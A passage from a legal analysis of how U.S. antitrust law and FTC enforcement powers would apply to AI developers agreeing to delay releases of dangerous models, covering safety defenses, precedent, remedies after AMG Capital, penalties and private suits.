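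The statement could have some influence in state courts. A customer who sued over a delayed model under the Massachusetts law from the U-Haul case could cite the 2022 test, and the court might give it some weight, though probably less than it would give *Ethyl*.

The policy statement would mainly affect decisions inside the agency. Staff lawyers would use it to decide which conduct to investigate, and the commissioners could apply it when they ruled on the case. A developer that lost could then ask the Second or Ninth Circuit to review the order under the stricter precedents of the 1980s.

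## Safety as a justification for withholding models

Under the FTC's 2022 test, the signed agreement and the public invitation both look unfair unless the developers can justify them. The developers would argue that the models are dangerous. Engineers, dentists and trial lawyers have all argued before the Supreme Court that their restraints protected the public or improved a service, and they all lost. But a developer can use the danger of the models in three different defenses, and those losses weaken one of them far more than the other two.

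### One danger, three defenses

Suppose a new model can break into hospital computers without human help.

Developers raising a competitive-benefit defense would accept that they restrained one another but argue that the market works better as a result. They might say, for example, that customers buy more AI services when they trust the models. Courts regularly weigh such benefits under the rule of reason.

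Companies that jointly delayed a model and raised a social-benefit defense would argue that the delay protected people who never bought the model, such as a hospital's patients. They would be asking the court to accept less competition in return for less danger to those people.

Companies using an independent-decision defense would deny that they restrained one another. They would argue that each held back its own model for its own reason. The danger would matter only as evidence of that reason, so the judge would not have to decide whether the delay was good for anyone.

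The companies in the parallel delay need only the defense that each decided independently. They could cite the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), although the engineers lost that case. Justice Stevens wrote that a buyer may reasonably care more about safety than price, that a seller may choose on its own not to discuss a price until it understands the job, and that antitrust law does not reach "such individual decisions". Under *Ethyl*, an independent business reason also counts strongly against a charge based on parallel conduct.

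Companies that sign an agreement lose this defense. Even if each board would have chosen to wait 90 days on its own, once it signs, it can no longer change its mind when the engineers finish early or a large customer asks for the model.

The defenses can also undermine one another. If the developers say that each would have waited anyway, they cannot also claim that the agreement improved safety. But arguing that competition makes it hard to slow down alone, as the July signatories did, comes close to admitting that the agreement changed what they did.

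### The engineers' ban on bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, of whom about 12,000 were consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges, office buildings and factories. From 1964 the society's code of ethics forbade them to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The client chose on background and reputation, then negotiated a fee, and could turn to another engineer if the talks failed. The government sued the society in 1972 under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

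The society answered that bidding was dangerous because designing an economical structure takes difficult and expensive testing and calculation, and an engineer who had won a job with the lowest price would be tempted to do inferior work.

The trial judge ruled against the engineering society's ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether bidding led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the judge should have considered that question, and held that it was unnecessary. Justice Stevens explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not admit every reasonable argument for a restraint. Courts use it to determine whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Whether competition serves the public is a question for Congress, which answered yes by passing the Sherman Act. He called the society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault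 on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

This part of the opinion is the most discouraging for AI developers, because a judge could rule against them without weighing even excellent evidence that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks.

Stevens also rejected a special rule for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, he wrote, and exceptions for such goods "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The Court objected to judges protecting the public by "conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers", and that objection did not depend on the size of the danger. The developers would rightly reply that a defective car does not threaten a thousand hospitals at once, but a greater danger makes a stronger case for legislation. Stevens noted that Congress has exempted several industries, including insurance and farm cooperatives.

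The society also argued that its rule affected only the timing of competition, since clients could still bargain after choosing an engineer. Stevens answered that bargaining between one seller and one buyer is not competition among sellers. The developers could make the timing argument more convincingly, because their new models would compete for the same customers from day 91. But the Court added that it would judge even a rule about timing by its effect on competition, and customers could not choose among the new models for 90 days.

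The society also pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to select engineers in much the way the society's code required. The Court replied that one buyer's decision to put quality first does not entitle the sellers to impose it on every other buyer. By the same logic, if the federal government refused to buy models above the cyberattack threshold, that would not entitle the developers to withhold them from everyone else.

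Only five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but wanted to leave some room for professional rules that reduce competition overall. His view is unlikely to help AI developers, because they are not a licensed profession and the Court has since become more united. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college sports authorities asked for lenient treatment because their rules served social purposes beyond competition. The justices unanimously refused, citing the engineers and the trial lawyers as litigants who had made the same request and lost.

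### The dentists' x-rays

The dispute in the Supreme Court's *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) began when insurers tried to pay only for the "least expensive yet adequate treatment". To check claims, they asked dentists for x-rays. The Indiana Dental Association, to which about 85% of the state's dentists belonged, persuaded many of them to pledge not to send any. It gave up the campaign for fear of antitrust liability and accepted an FTC order in 1979.

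Fewer than 100 dentists continued the refusal through a new body, the Indiana Federation of Dentists. They called it a union and made the refusal a "work rule". Although the group was small, it enrolled nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette, and insurers in those areas could not get x-rays with their claim forms.

The Federation argued that an x-ray alone is a poor basis for a diagnosis, so insurers who relied on one would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as a matter of law because, like the engineers' argument, it assumed that customers who get what they ask for will make unwise and even dangerous choices. The argument also failed on the facts, because the FTC had considered it and found no evidence that the insurers' reviews had harmed any patient.

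The signed agreement closely fits the Court's description of the offense. The dentists had agreed to withhold a service that their customers wanted, and such an agreement is lawful only if it has "some countervailing procompetitive virtue", such as making a market more efficient. The dentists were not entitled to decide that "customers do not need that which they demand". The FTC did not have to analyze the market in detail, because it had shown that insurers in two areas actually went without the service.

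The developers could try to distinguish *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, in which dentists who withheld x-rays from insurers claimed to protect patients from the choices of their own insurers. The developers would be protecting strangers from what customers might do with a model. But *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* weakens this distinction, because the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' safety defense of their ban on competitive bidding even though unsafe structures can kill people who never hired an engineer.

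The Federation also claimed that Indiana law prohibited insurance clerks from evaluating x-rays. The Court said that even if the law did, competitors may not collude to stop an unlawful practice unless the state actively supervises them. A developer that thinks a release would break a state AI law can decline to release its own model, but it cannot organize its rivals to do the same.

The FTC brought the case under Section 5, but its only ground was that the dentists had violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A court may uphold an agency only on the ground the agency chose, so the justices applied Sherman Act law and did not decide which justifications count against a standalone Section 5 claim. The developers could therefore rely on *Sperry & Hutchinson*, which lets the FTC condemn conduct by reference to public values outside the antitrust laws, and argue that fairness requires it to consider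 the same values when they favor the accused. No court is known to have accepted that argument, and the FTC's 2022 policy statement leaves little room for it.

### The lawyers' boycott

The lawyers who stopped taking poor defendants' cases in Washington in 1983 probably had the most sympathetic reason of the three groups. Their pay had been capped since 1970 at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. Better pay would attract more lawyers, who could then give each client more time. About 90% of the lawyers who regularly did the work joined the boycott, which raised the rate to $35.

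The Supreme Court's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) recounts that the FTC's administrative judge wanted to dismiss the complaint over the lawyers' boycott. City officials thought the boycott had done good on balance, and the judge concluded that "there was no harm done". The commissioners disagreed because the boycott would cost the city another $4 million to $5 million a year.

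The Supreme Court assumed in the lawyers' favor that the old rates were unreasonably low, that clients got better representation after the increase, and that the city would not have raised the rates without a boycott. It still ruled against the lawyers because judges do not assess "the social utility or political wisdom of price-fixing agreements".

The developers' motives look better in that they would give up sales by withholding a finished model, while the lawyers wanted more money. The Court had earlier protected a boycott of white merchants by Black citizens in Mississippi, partly because the boycotters sought no special advantage for themselves. But those boycotters were customers, whereas the developers are competitors who would each gain from the agreement, since each could slow down without losing ground to the other two.

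The opinion also makes it easier to classify the signed agreement as price fixing, which would rule out any justification. It quotes with approval a lower court's view that restricting supply is "the essence of 'price-fixing'", whether the companies agree on price or on output. Felstead therefore sees a considerable risk that courts would condemn a pausing agreement outright. Felstead thinks a scheme with an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers at least an arguable case for the rule of reason. Courts are also slower to presume harm from a type of agreement they have not seen before, which would help the first AI developers sued over such an agreement.

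### The 2022 rules on justification

The FTC's 2022 policy statement adopts most of these limits. Once the agency has shown that conduct is unfair, the company has the burden of justifying it and must prove that:

- the reason is of a kind that antitrust law recognizes, and is not a pretext
- the restriction is narrowly tailored, so that it harms competition as little as possible
- the benefits arise in the market where the harm occurs
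- the benefits outweigh the harm

The FTC says that the more plainly unfair the conduct is, the less likely any justification is to succeed, and that it may matter whether the people harmed share in the benefits. It does not promise to compare costs and benefits numerically. It also concedes that little case law addresses which justifications count in a standalone Section 5 case.

That makes the results hard to predict, as JD Supra observes. Wilson warned in dissent that even a legitimate business reason might not count once the FTC had called conduct unfair on its face. The FTC would at least demand an unusually good justification for the signed agreement.

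The strength of the safety justification depends heavily on the agreement's terms. The signed agreement's 90-day hold depends on a test result, whereas under an open-ended hold, the same three companies would promise to withhold their next models until they all agreed that the time was right, with no test.

**Pretext.** With the test, investigators can check whether the model really failed, whether engineers worked on the problem during the 90 days, and whether a chip shortage would have delayed the release anyway. With the open-ended hold, they have only the executives' word. Some critics already doubt the industry's word. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Internal messages could settle whether safety is a pretext, as they nearly did in the case of the dentists, where one of the Federation's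 founders had told colleagues in 1974, "The name of the game is money."

The signed agreement is fairly narrowly tailored in scope, since it doesn't restrict training or existing models. Its weakness is that the delay lasts a fixed 90 days. If engineers make a model safe in 30 days, customers wait another 60 for no reason. If nobody has solved the problem by day 90, the company may release a dangerous model, and the FTC will question the purpose of the delay.

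The companies could fix the first defect by allowing each model's release as soon as it passes a new test. The second is harder to fix, because dropping the end date would protect the public better but could restrain competition indefinitely. The least bad solution is probably to let each company decide for itself after 90 days. The open-ended hold does not present these choices, because it gives every company a veto over its rivals' releases and sets no condition for ending the delay.

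The FTC would also ask why the companies needed a promise when they could have warned one another about the danger and let each decide for itself, as in the shared testing scheme. The companies would have to answer that each feared the others would release first. That may be true, but it treats competition itself as the problem, as the engineers' argument did.

**Benefits in the same market.** A joint delay harms customers who wait for a better model. Most of the people it protects are potential victims of cyberattacks, and many of them buy no advanced AI. Some customers are also potential victims, such as a bank that pays for a coding model and runs software that attackers could target with a stronger one. The developers should collect evidence about such customers. They could then count the attacks their customers avoided as a benefit, but probably not the ones that hospitals and households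 avoided.

This rule is less settled in the courts than the FTC's wording suggests. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court considered benefits to sports fans as a possible justification for harm to athletes, who sell their labor in a different market. Some outside groups objected to that comparison, but the parties did not, so the justices did not decide whether benefits in one market can justify harm in another.

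When weighing harms against benefits, an economist can put an upper bound on what customers lose from a delay limited to 90 days, but not from an open-ended one. An open-ended delay would almost certainly fail every part of the FTC's test. The signed agreement could pass the pretext part and, with better terms, the tailoring part, but most of its benefits would still go to people outside the market.

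### The best case for the developers

To win, the developers have to show that delaying a dangerous model benefits competition. They have three serious arguments for this, based on customers' trust, common standards and the future supply of models.

The argument that joint delays protect trust in AI starts from a market failure. Customers cannot easily tell before buying whether a model will attack a network without being told to. If one does, customers may stop trusting all advanced models, so the careless developer bears only part of the loss. Delaying releases jointly could prevent such an attack and keep more people buying AI services from all developers.

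The best authority for this is the Supreme Court's *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999). The association restricted its members' advertisements about discounts and quality, and said it was preventing deception. An appeals court upheld the FTC's case after a "quick look", a shortened form of the rule of reason for restraints whose harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. The justices decided, by five votes to four, that the harm was not obvious enough. As the law firm Wiggin explains, the Court gave weight to the difficulty of making informed choices about professional services. The case went back to the appeals court, where the FTC lost.

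The FTC could reply that the Californian dentists limited what members said about their work, while the developers would limit the supply of the product. The decision also left the Indiana dentists' case intact. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory For Dentists In Supreme Court has Limited Significance* notes that courts can still condemn some restraints without proof of market power. If customers lack information, the natural remedy is to publish the test results. The developers would also have to prove that distrust spreads from one company to another. They could first check whether their own customers left after the unrequested cyberattacks that Amodei described in September.

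The argument from common standards has a firmer legal basis. Rivals often agree on how to test or label products, which helps customers compare them. In a footnote to the engineers' case, the Supreme Court accepted that some restraints related to product safety are lawful. They must have no anticompetitive effect and must be reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or avoiding product liability, meaning that they support that purpose and do not go much beyond it. Felstead suggests exploring whether a common auditor could count as a standard-setting body, since federal law guarantees that such bodies' standards work is judged under the rule of reason.

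But the footnote's example, *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), concerned a single manufacturer that stopped a wholesaler from selling its professional hair products to the general public, not an agreement among manufacturers to keep their products off the market. Even under the rule of reason, the auditor's argument would be considered but could still fail. It is a good defense of the shared testing scheme, because a standard for measuring cyberattack skill leaves every developer free to compete. It is a poor defense of the signed agreement, which bars them all from selling a high-scoring model for 90 days.

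The developers' last argument is that a short hold now could mean more AI later. If a model caused a disaster, governments might ban a whole class of models for years, and customers would lose access for far longer than the 90-day hold. The Supreme Court traced the rule of reason to *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), in which an English court enforced a bakery seller's promise not to compete with the buyer. The public lost one possible baker in one area for a limited time, but people had more reason to build up businesses because they could sell them.

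The analogy fails because the two promises serve different purposes. The baker's promise was part of a sale, and without it the bakery would have been worth less to the buyer. The three developers are not selling or building anything together, so their promise to wait supports no larger transaction. That promise is certain to do harm and helps only if it prevents a disaster, which it might not do because other developers can still release comparable models.

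The analogy would be stronger if the hold were part of a joint effort to fix the problem. Suppose the three companies' engineers were building a filter against cyberattacks, which none could finish alone, and the companies agreed not to release their models until it worked. The hold would then support a real collaboration that was meant to produce something. The developers would still have to explain why one company could not contribute to the filter unless the others promised not to sell.

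One appeals court has come close to accepting a social benefit as a justification. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the government challenged an agreement among leading universities to award financial aid only according to need. MIT, the only university to go to trial, argued that the agreement made it more accessible to poorer students. The Third Circuit ordered the trial judge to consider this argument more fully, partly because wider access also gives students more choice. The parties settled before the judge could do so. The decision suggests how developers should present their case, but the court relied heavily on the universities' nonprofit character, which the developers do not share.

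### The experts' disagreement in November 2026

The antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 disagreed on whether safety should count at all. The Chamber offered them two positions, the first being that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from a bare restraint on competition. The second was that an agreement to slow innovation is legally risky whatever its motive, so companies need an exemption or guidance. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and described the balance of opinion without giving numbers, so the answers are more useful for their reasoning than as a poll.

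Some who opposed special treatment did not trust the developers. One preferred regulation in advance, writing that the companies had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. Another accepted that legal uncertainty might discourage some useful cooperation, but thought a standard-setting organization could address safety under existing law.

Some experts opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One of them suggested prompt advisory opinions and thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another wished for more confidence in the agencies that would write the guidance.

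The sharpest objection came from an expert who rejected the idea that existing law can approve as much restraint as safety requires. The expert thought this would invite agencies and courts to offset a loss of competition with another kind of benefit, which the engineers' case arguably forbids and the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to do. Once the agencies accept safety as an excuse, other industries will ask them to accept other social goals. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because an agency can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

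Only one published answer was open to an exemption. Its author wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, and feared a "slippery slope" without one.

The objection to trading competition for safety is persuasive as a reading of the three Supreme Court cases, but it also applies to FTC guidance. If safety cannot excuse a loss of competition, the FTC cannot make the signed agreement lawful by announcing that 90 days of safety work justify the delay. It can still usefully explain which forms of cooperation, such as common test methods, do not reduce competition.

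The FTC has discretion over which cases to bring, and commissioners may consider whatever they think important when deciding. Commissioner Michael Pertschuk, for example, voted against the complaint over the lawyers' boycott. He agreed that it alleged a violation but thought the case was a poor use of the agency's scarce resources. Commissioners who believed that a joint pause had prevented a disaster could likewise vote against a complaint, though customers could still sue under the Sherman Act.

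## Orders, injunctions and money after AMG Capital

If the commissioners voted for a complaint over the signed agreement, the 90 days would almost certainly run out before the case ended. The FTC's own tribunal takes years and can at most order a company to stop. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal judge for an injunction, and the judge can act within weeks. But the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that judges cannot use Section 13(b) to make a company pay.

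### From investigation to final order

According to the FTC's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), a case begins with an investigation, which the agency usually keeps secret. FTC staff can demand documents, testimony and written answers. A company that objects can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

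The agency can also order a company to file a special report under Section 6(b) of the Act without accusing it of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to learn about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and its staff published a report a year later. It could similarly order three developers to report everything they told one another about release dates. eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) sets the maximum penalty for ignoring such an order at only $698 a day, but a judge can also order the company to answer.

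The commissioners can issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. A company that settles admits nothing and gives up its right to appeal. The public then normally has 30 days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final.

If the company contests the complaint, FTC lawyers present the case to an administrative law judge, who holds a trial-like hearing and writes an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, who issue the agency's final decision. Their order generally takes effect 60 days after the company receives it, unless the commissioners or a court suspend it. During those 60 days, the company can ask a federal court of appeals to review the order, and the side that loses there can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

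Under the FTC's rules, the hearing normally begins eight months after the complaint. Even if the agency charged the three developers on the day they signed, testimony would probably begin about five months after the delay ended. The later stages take much longer, as four contested cases show.

| Case | Conduct | Complaint | Commissioners' decision | Appeals court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
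| *Ethyl* | Pricing practices for lead additives | 1979 | 1983 | 1984, FTC lost |
| *McWane* | Exclusive dealing in pipe fittings | 2012 | 2014 | 2015, FTC won |
| *1-800 Contacts* | Agreements among contact lens sellers to limit search advertising | 2016 | 2018 | 2021, FTC lost |
| *Impax* | Agreement to delay a generic drug | 2017 | 2019 | 2021, FTC won |

*McWane* took a little over three years from complaint to appeal, and the others took between four and five.

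*Impax* is the most instructive case for AI developers because it involved a promise not to release a product. In 2010 Impax, a generic drug company, agreed to keep its version of the painkiller Opana ER off the market until January 2013 in return for more than $100 million from Endo, which sold the original. The FTC won on appeal eight years after the delay ended, and its order only barred Impax from making similar deals.

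Settlements are quicker, but not by enough to matter here. Valassis and U-Haul each settled roughly two years after the earnings calls at issue. The FTC could move faster against a signed and published agreement because it would not have to work out what the companies had said to one another, but it would still have to build a case that could survive an appeal.

### What an order could forbid

An order against the signed agreement would end it and forbid the three developers from making another. It could also forbid conduct the FTC had not proved, if the ban was reasonably related to the violation. Lawyers call this "fencing in", which is meant to stop a company from reaching the same result by a slightly different route. For example, the commissioners might ban private exchanges of launch schedules and forbid the companies from letting a common evaluator set release dates. They would probably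 also require regular compliance reports.

The FTC could allow the shared testing to continue but require the evaluator to keep a model's scores confidential until the model was on sale. A ban on conditional offers to rivals would be enough to address the public invitation.

An order against the parallel delay would be much harder to write. The FTC could at least order the producers in *Ethyl* to change their contracts, but three developers that postponed their models separately have no contract to change.

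Conduct orders commonly last 20 years, as Valassis's did. An order issued in 2027 would still bind an AI developer in 2047, and broad wording could prevent cooperation that everyone had come to think necessary. The developer could ask the FTC to modify the order if the facts or the law changed, but it would need permission just when it wanted to act quickly. The developers' lawyers should therefore negotiate exceptions for warnings about specific dangers and for delays that a law requires.

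The FTC could hardly order a developer to release a model. It does have the power to require companies to act. In the 1960s it made Pfizer and American Cyanamid license a patent on the antibiotic tetracycline, and a federal appeals court upheld the order. But that patent already existed in a fixed form, and other companies were ready to use it. To compel a release, the FTC would have to decide which version of the model the company must sell, with what safeguards and at what price, and it would share the blame if a customer then used the model to attack a hospital.

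A more basic obstacle is that the developers' violation would be their promise to one another, and the remedy is to free them from that promise. The FTC ordered the Indiana Federation of Dentists to stop organizing refusals to send x-rays to insurers, but each dentist could still decide alone whether to send them.

If competitive pressure is as intense as the developers' employees described in July, one company would probably release its model after an order, and the others would follow. But all three might keep waiting, each for its own reasons, in which case the order would not have helped customers.

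### The quick injunction

Section 13(b), which Congress added in 1973, is the FTC's only tool that could interrupt a 90-day delay. As the Congressional Research Service's *Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook?* (2018) explains, it covers two kinds of injunction. A preliminary injunction stops the conduct while the administrative case goes on. A permanent injunction, which a court may grant "in proper cases", needs no administrative case.

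In competition cases, the FTC has used the provision mainly to hold up mergers. These suits can move very fast. On June 12, 2023, the agency asked a federal court in San Francisco to stop Microsoft from buying the game publisher Activision Blizzard. The judge temporarily blocked the deal the next day, heard five days of evidence and ruled for Microsoft about four weeks after the request. But the FTC had already been investigating that deal for well over a year. It would not have that time to prepare if developers announced a joint pause one day and began it the next.

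To get a preliminary injunction, the FTC has to show that the injunction would serve the public interest. The court decides this by "weighing the equities" and considering the agency's likelihood of ultimate success. Companies have argued that the FTC should now have to meet a stricter test, because in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) the Supreme Court required the labor board to satisfy the traditional rules for injunctions. That argument is weaker against the FTC, because Congress wrote a more specific standard into Section 13(b) than into the labor board's statute.

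The weighing of equities could give the developers a chance to argue that competition itself is dangerous. Under the engineers' case, a judge may not consider that argument when deciding whether an agreement is lawful, but a judge deciding whether to suspend the agreement immediately has to consider what the public might lose. In a merger case, an injunction usually keeps things as they are, because two companies are hard to separate once they have combined. An injunction against a release restraint would change them by letting the developers sell models that nobody could fully recall after attackers had used them.

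No court has faced that question, and judges in merger cases usually give most weight to the public's interest in effective antitrust enforcement. But a judge who saw good evidence that a model could break into hospitals' computer systems might well refuse a preliminary injunction, even if they expected the FTC to win the case. The agreement would then probably expire before anyone ruled on its legality.

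### The payday lender and the meaning of "injunction"

Scott Tucker controlled a group of companies that made small, short-term loans over the internet. A typical contract listed a total repayment of $390 on a $300 loan. Under the fine print, however, the loan renewed automatically unless the customer took steps to prevent it. The lender kept withdrawing fees from the customer's bank account, and the loan could end up costing $975. Between 2008 and 2012, Tucker's companies made more than five million such loans.

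The FTC sued in federal court under Section 13(b), alleging deception, without first bringing a case in its own tribunal. The trial judge granted a permanent injunction and ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion in restitution, which returns money to the people who lost it, and disgorgement, which takes away the profits of a violation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award.

Its ruling was not unusual. Since the 1980s, several appeals courts had reasoned that when Congress lets a judge grant an injunction, the judge can also use the other traditional powers of a court of equity unless Congress says otherwise. By 2021 the FTC was relying on this reasoning to collect very large sums in antitrust cases as well as fraud cases. In 2015, for example, the drug company Cephalon agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle an FTC case over deals that delayed generic versions of its sleep-disorder drug.

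The Supreme Court reversed the award on April 22, 2021. Justice Breyer wrote for all nine justices. The official summary in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) sets out the steps of the argument:

1. Section 13(b) mentions a "permanent injunction" and no other final remedy. An injunction controls future conduct, while restitution and disgorgement deal with the past.
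2. Other parts of the FTC Act do provide for money, but only under conditions. In 1975, two years after Section 13(b), Congress passed Section 19, which allows consumer redress after the FTC has completed an administrative case.
3. Congress would hardly have written those conditions if the FTC could already get the same money without meeting them.

The FTC replied that Congress had amended the Act in 1994 and 2006 without rejecting the lower courts' reading. The justices did not take this as approval, because the amendments had not changed the relevant words. They also left it to Congress to decide whether the remaining remedies protected consumers enough.

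After *AMG*, the FTC can still go straight to court, but it can no longer collect money there under Section 13(b). It can ask for a preliminary injunction during an administrative case, or for a permanent injunction alone. The decision relieved Tucker of the payment but left in place the ban on future deception, which had never depended on the money.

The monetary remedy lost in AMG Capital may have been less useful against a release restraint than against drug companies. Endo and Cephalon were protecting sales of expensive drugs, and an economist could estimate what those sales were worth. The three developers would give up sales of their new models for 90 days, though they might save on computing, and each would keep some customers whom a rival's better model would have attracted. Even before 2021, a court could have ordered the developers to hand over these gains only if the FTC could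 reasonably estimate them.

In July 2021 the House of Representatives passed a bill to reverse *AMG* by restoring restitution and disgorgement under Section 13(b), but the Senate never approved it. In July 2025 the FTC still described the section only as a source of injunctions, and no later statute is known to have changed it.

### Why Section 19 does not fill the gap

The justices in *AMG* pointed to Section 19 as the proper way to recover money, but it covers "unfair or deceptive" acts or practices, the consumer protection half of Section 5, and not unfair methods of competition. The FTC therefore could not use it against a joint delay challenged only as an unfair method of competition.

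Under Section 19, a finding that the signed agreement was an unfair method of competition would not by itself let the FTC recover any money for customers. The agency's overview is confusing on this point because its chart of antitrust powers lists redress under Section 19, but the chart does not change what the statute allows.

The FTC could charge the same delay as an unfair act or practice. It would then have to show that the delay substantially injured consumers, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. To recover money, after winning its administrative case and every appeal, it would have to prove to a federal judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Developers who publish their agreement and give their real reasons for it are not acting dishonestly or fraudulently.

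The result could be different for a developer that lied. Suppose a company sold yearly subscriptions by promising a new model in March, when it had already agreed with its rivals to hold the model back until June. Its customers would have a fairly ordinary complaint about deception. The FTC might eventually get their money back under Section 19, but it would be acting against the false promise rather than the coordination.

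### When the pause is already over

Section 13(b) can also make short delays harder to challenge, because it lets the FTC sue only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. A developer whose pause ended last month may be doing neither.

The leading case, *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), concerned Vancocin, an antibiotic. The FTC alleged that ViroPharma had filed meritless petitions with the Food and Drug Administration to keep generic versions off the market. According to Jones Day's *Third Circuit Limits FTC* (2019), the agency claimed that consumers overpaid "hundreds of millions of dollars" as a result. The alleged obstruction ended in April 2012, but the FTC did not sue until February 2017, when the company no longer owned the drug.

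The FTC argued that a past violation and a likelihood of another were enough for it to sue in federal court. The Third Circuit disagreed and read the statute to cover only "existing or impending conduct". The agency warned that wrongdoers could then escape by stopping as soon as it began to investigate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court answered that the FTC could still challenge past conduct in its own tribunal. It can, but Troutman's *Third Circuit Affirms Limit on FTC's Authority to Sue in Federal Court* describes those proceedings as notoriously "slow-moving".

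Under *Shire*, the FTC would in practice have until day 90 to sue over the signed agreement. A suit filed on day 91 would need evidence that the developers were about to delay another model together. If the agreement covered every future model above the threshold, the FTC could cite the agreement itself and point to the next model in training. A single pause is therefore less exposed to a federal injunction than a standing arrangement, although safety probably requires a standing arrangement.

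The Third Circuit's "about to violate" standard does not bind courts in California, where the FTC would probably sue. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *FTC v. Evans Products* (1985) that a judge may grant an injunction if the violations are "ongoing or likely to recur", and likely recurrence is easier to prove than an imminent violation. A developer that had praised its first pause and called for more would have trouble arguing that it would not join another.

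Elsewhere, a judge applied the stricter reading in the FTC's case against Meta. The agency sued in 2020, partly over rules that had kept competing apps from connecting to Facebook. Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed that part of the case in 2021 because Meta had dropped the rules in 2018. He rejected the rest in November 2025, after a trial over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the FTC "must prove a current or imminent legal violation", so it had to show that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial.

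The FTC has appealed, arguing that the judge should have looked at the market as it stood when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, May 2026). The agency was still pressing the appeal in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The dispute is about monopoly power, but the answer could matter to a short pause. The FTC could sue on day 60 and keep its case after the models were on sale if the date of the suit decides the question, but most joint delays would end too soon for a court to act if the trial date does.

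None of this protects a developer in the FTC's own tribunal. Section 5 lets the commissioners issue a complaint against a company that "has been or is using" an unfair method of competition. They could bring a case over the signed agreement a year after it expired and order the developer not to repeat it.

### The price of breaking an order

The FTC cannot fine a company for its first use of an unfair method of competition. A federal court can impose civil penalties, but only if the company violates a final order.

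The maximum penalty was $51,744 for each violation until January 17, 2025, when the FTC raised it to $53,088. It normally rises with inflation every January, but it did not change in 2026. Vought (2026) explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that a government shutdown had kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 price index, which the law requires agencies to use for the calculation.

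Suppose the FTC has won its case over the signed agreement, and the order is final. The three developers then agree to another pause and keep to it for 30 days. When a company continuously fails to obey an order, each day counts as a separate violation. The maximum penalty would be:

3 companies × 30 days × $53,088 = $4,777,920

Each company would owe at most $1,592,640. For a full 90 days, the total for all three would be $14,333,760.

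These amounts are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. A judge could also set the penalty well below the maximum, for instance because the companies had acted in good faith. Penalties of this size would not deter a developer that sincerely expected a disaster, or a cynical one that expected to save $10 million by waiting.

The government could try to count violations differently. In *United States v. ITT Continental Baking* (1975), a company under an order not to acquire certain bakeries argued that each purchase was a single violation, complete on the day of the sale. The Supreme Court allowed daily penalties for as long as the company kept what it had bought. The government might similarly treat each message about release dates as a separate violation, in addition to the days of delay. Penalties can be very large when an order protects individual consumers. Facebook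 paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken an FTC privacy order, but a joint delay would not involve millions of separate broken promises to users.

The other consequences of violating an FTC order would probably deter developers more than the money would. The court that imposes a penalty can also issue mandatory injunctions and "such other and further equitable relief" as it considers appropriate. A court of appeals that upholds the FTC's order also issues its own order enforcing it, and a company that disobeys the court's order risks being held in contempt. The developers would also have to explain to their customers and investors why they had violated a federal order after challenging it and losing.

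### Private lawsuits and state law

The Clayton Act gives triple damages to people injured by anything "forbidden in the antitrust laws". It defines that phrase to include the Sherman and Clayton Acts but not the FTC Act, which Congress had passed a few weeks earlier. A customer therefore cannot sue for damages in federal court based on a standalone Section 5 finding. The FTC's chart of remedies lists none for state officials or private parties under the FTC Act.

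This matters a great deal for the public invitation and very little for the signed agreement. Customers who read the blog post would normally have no federal claim for damages, even if the FTC proved its case. Customers could sue over the signed agreement under the Sherman Act without waiting for the agency, as the subscribers in *Buist* have done over the alleged agreement of September 2026. The FTC Act also provides that an FTC order does not relieve anyone of liability under the antitrust laws, so customers could still sue a developer that had settled with the agency.

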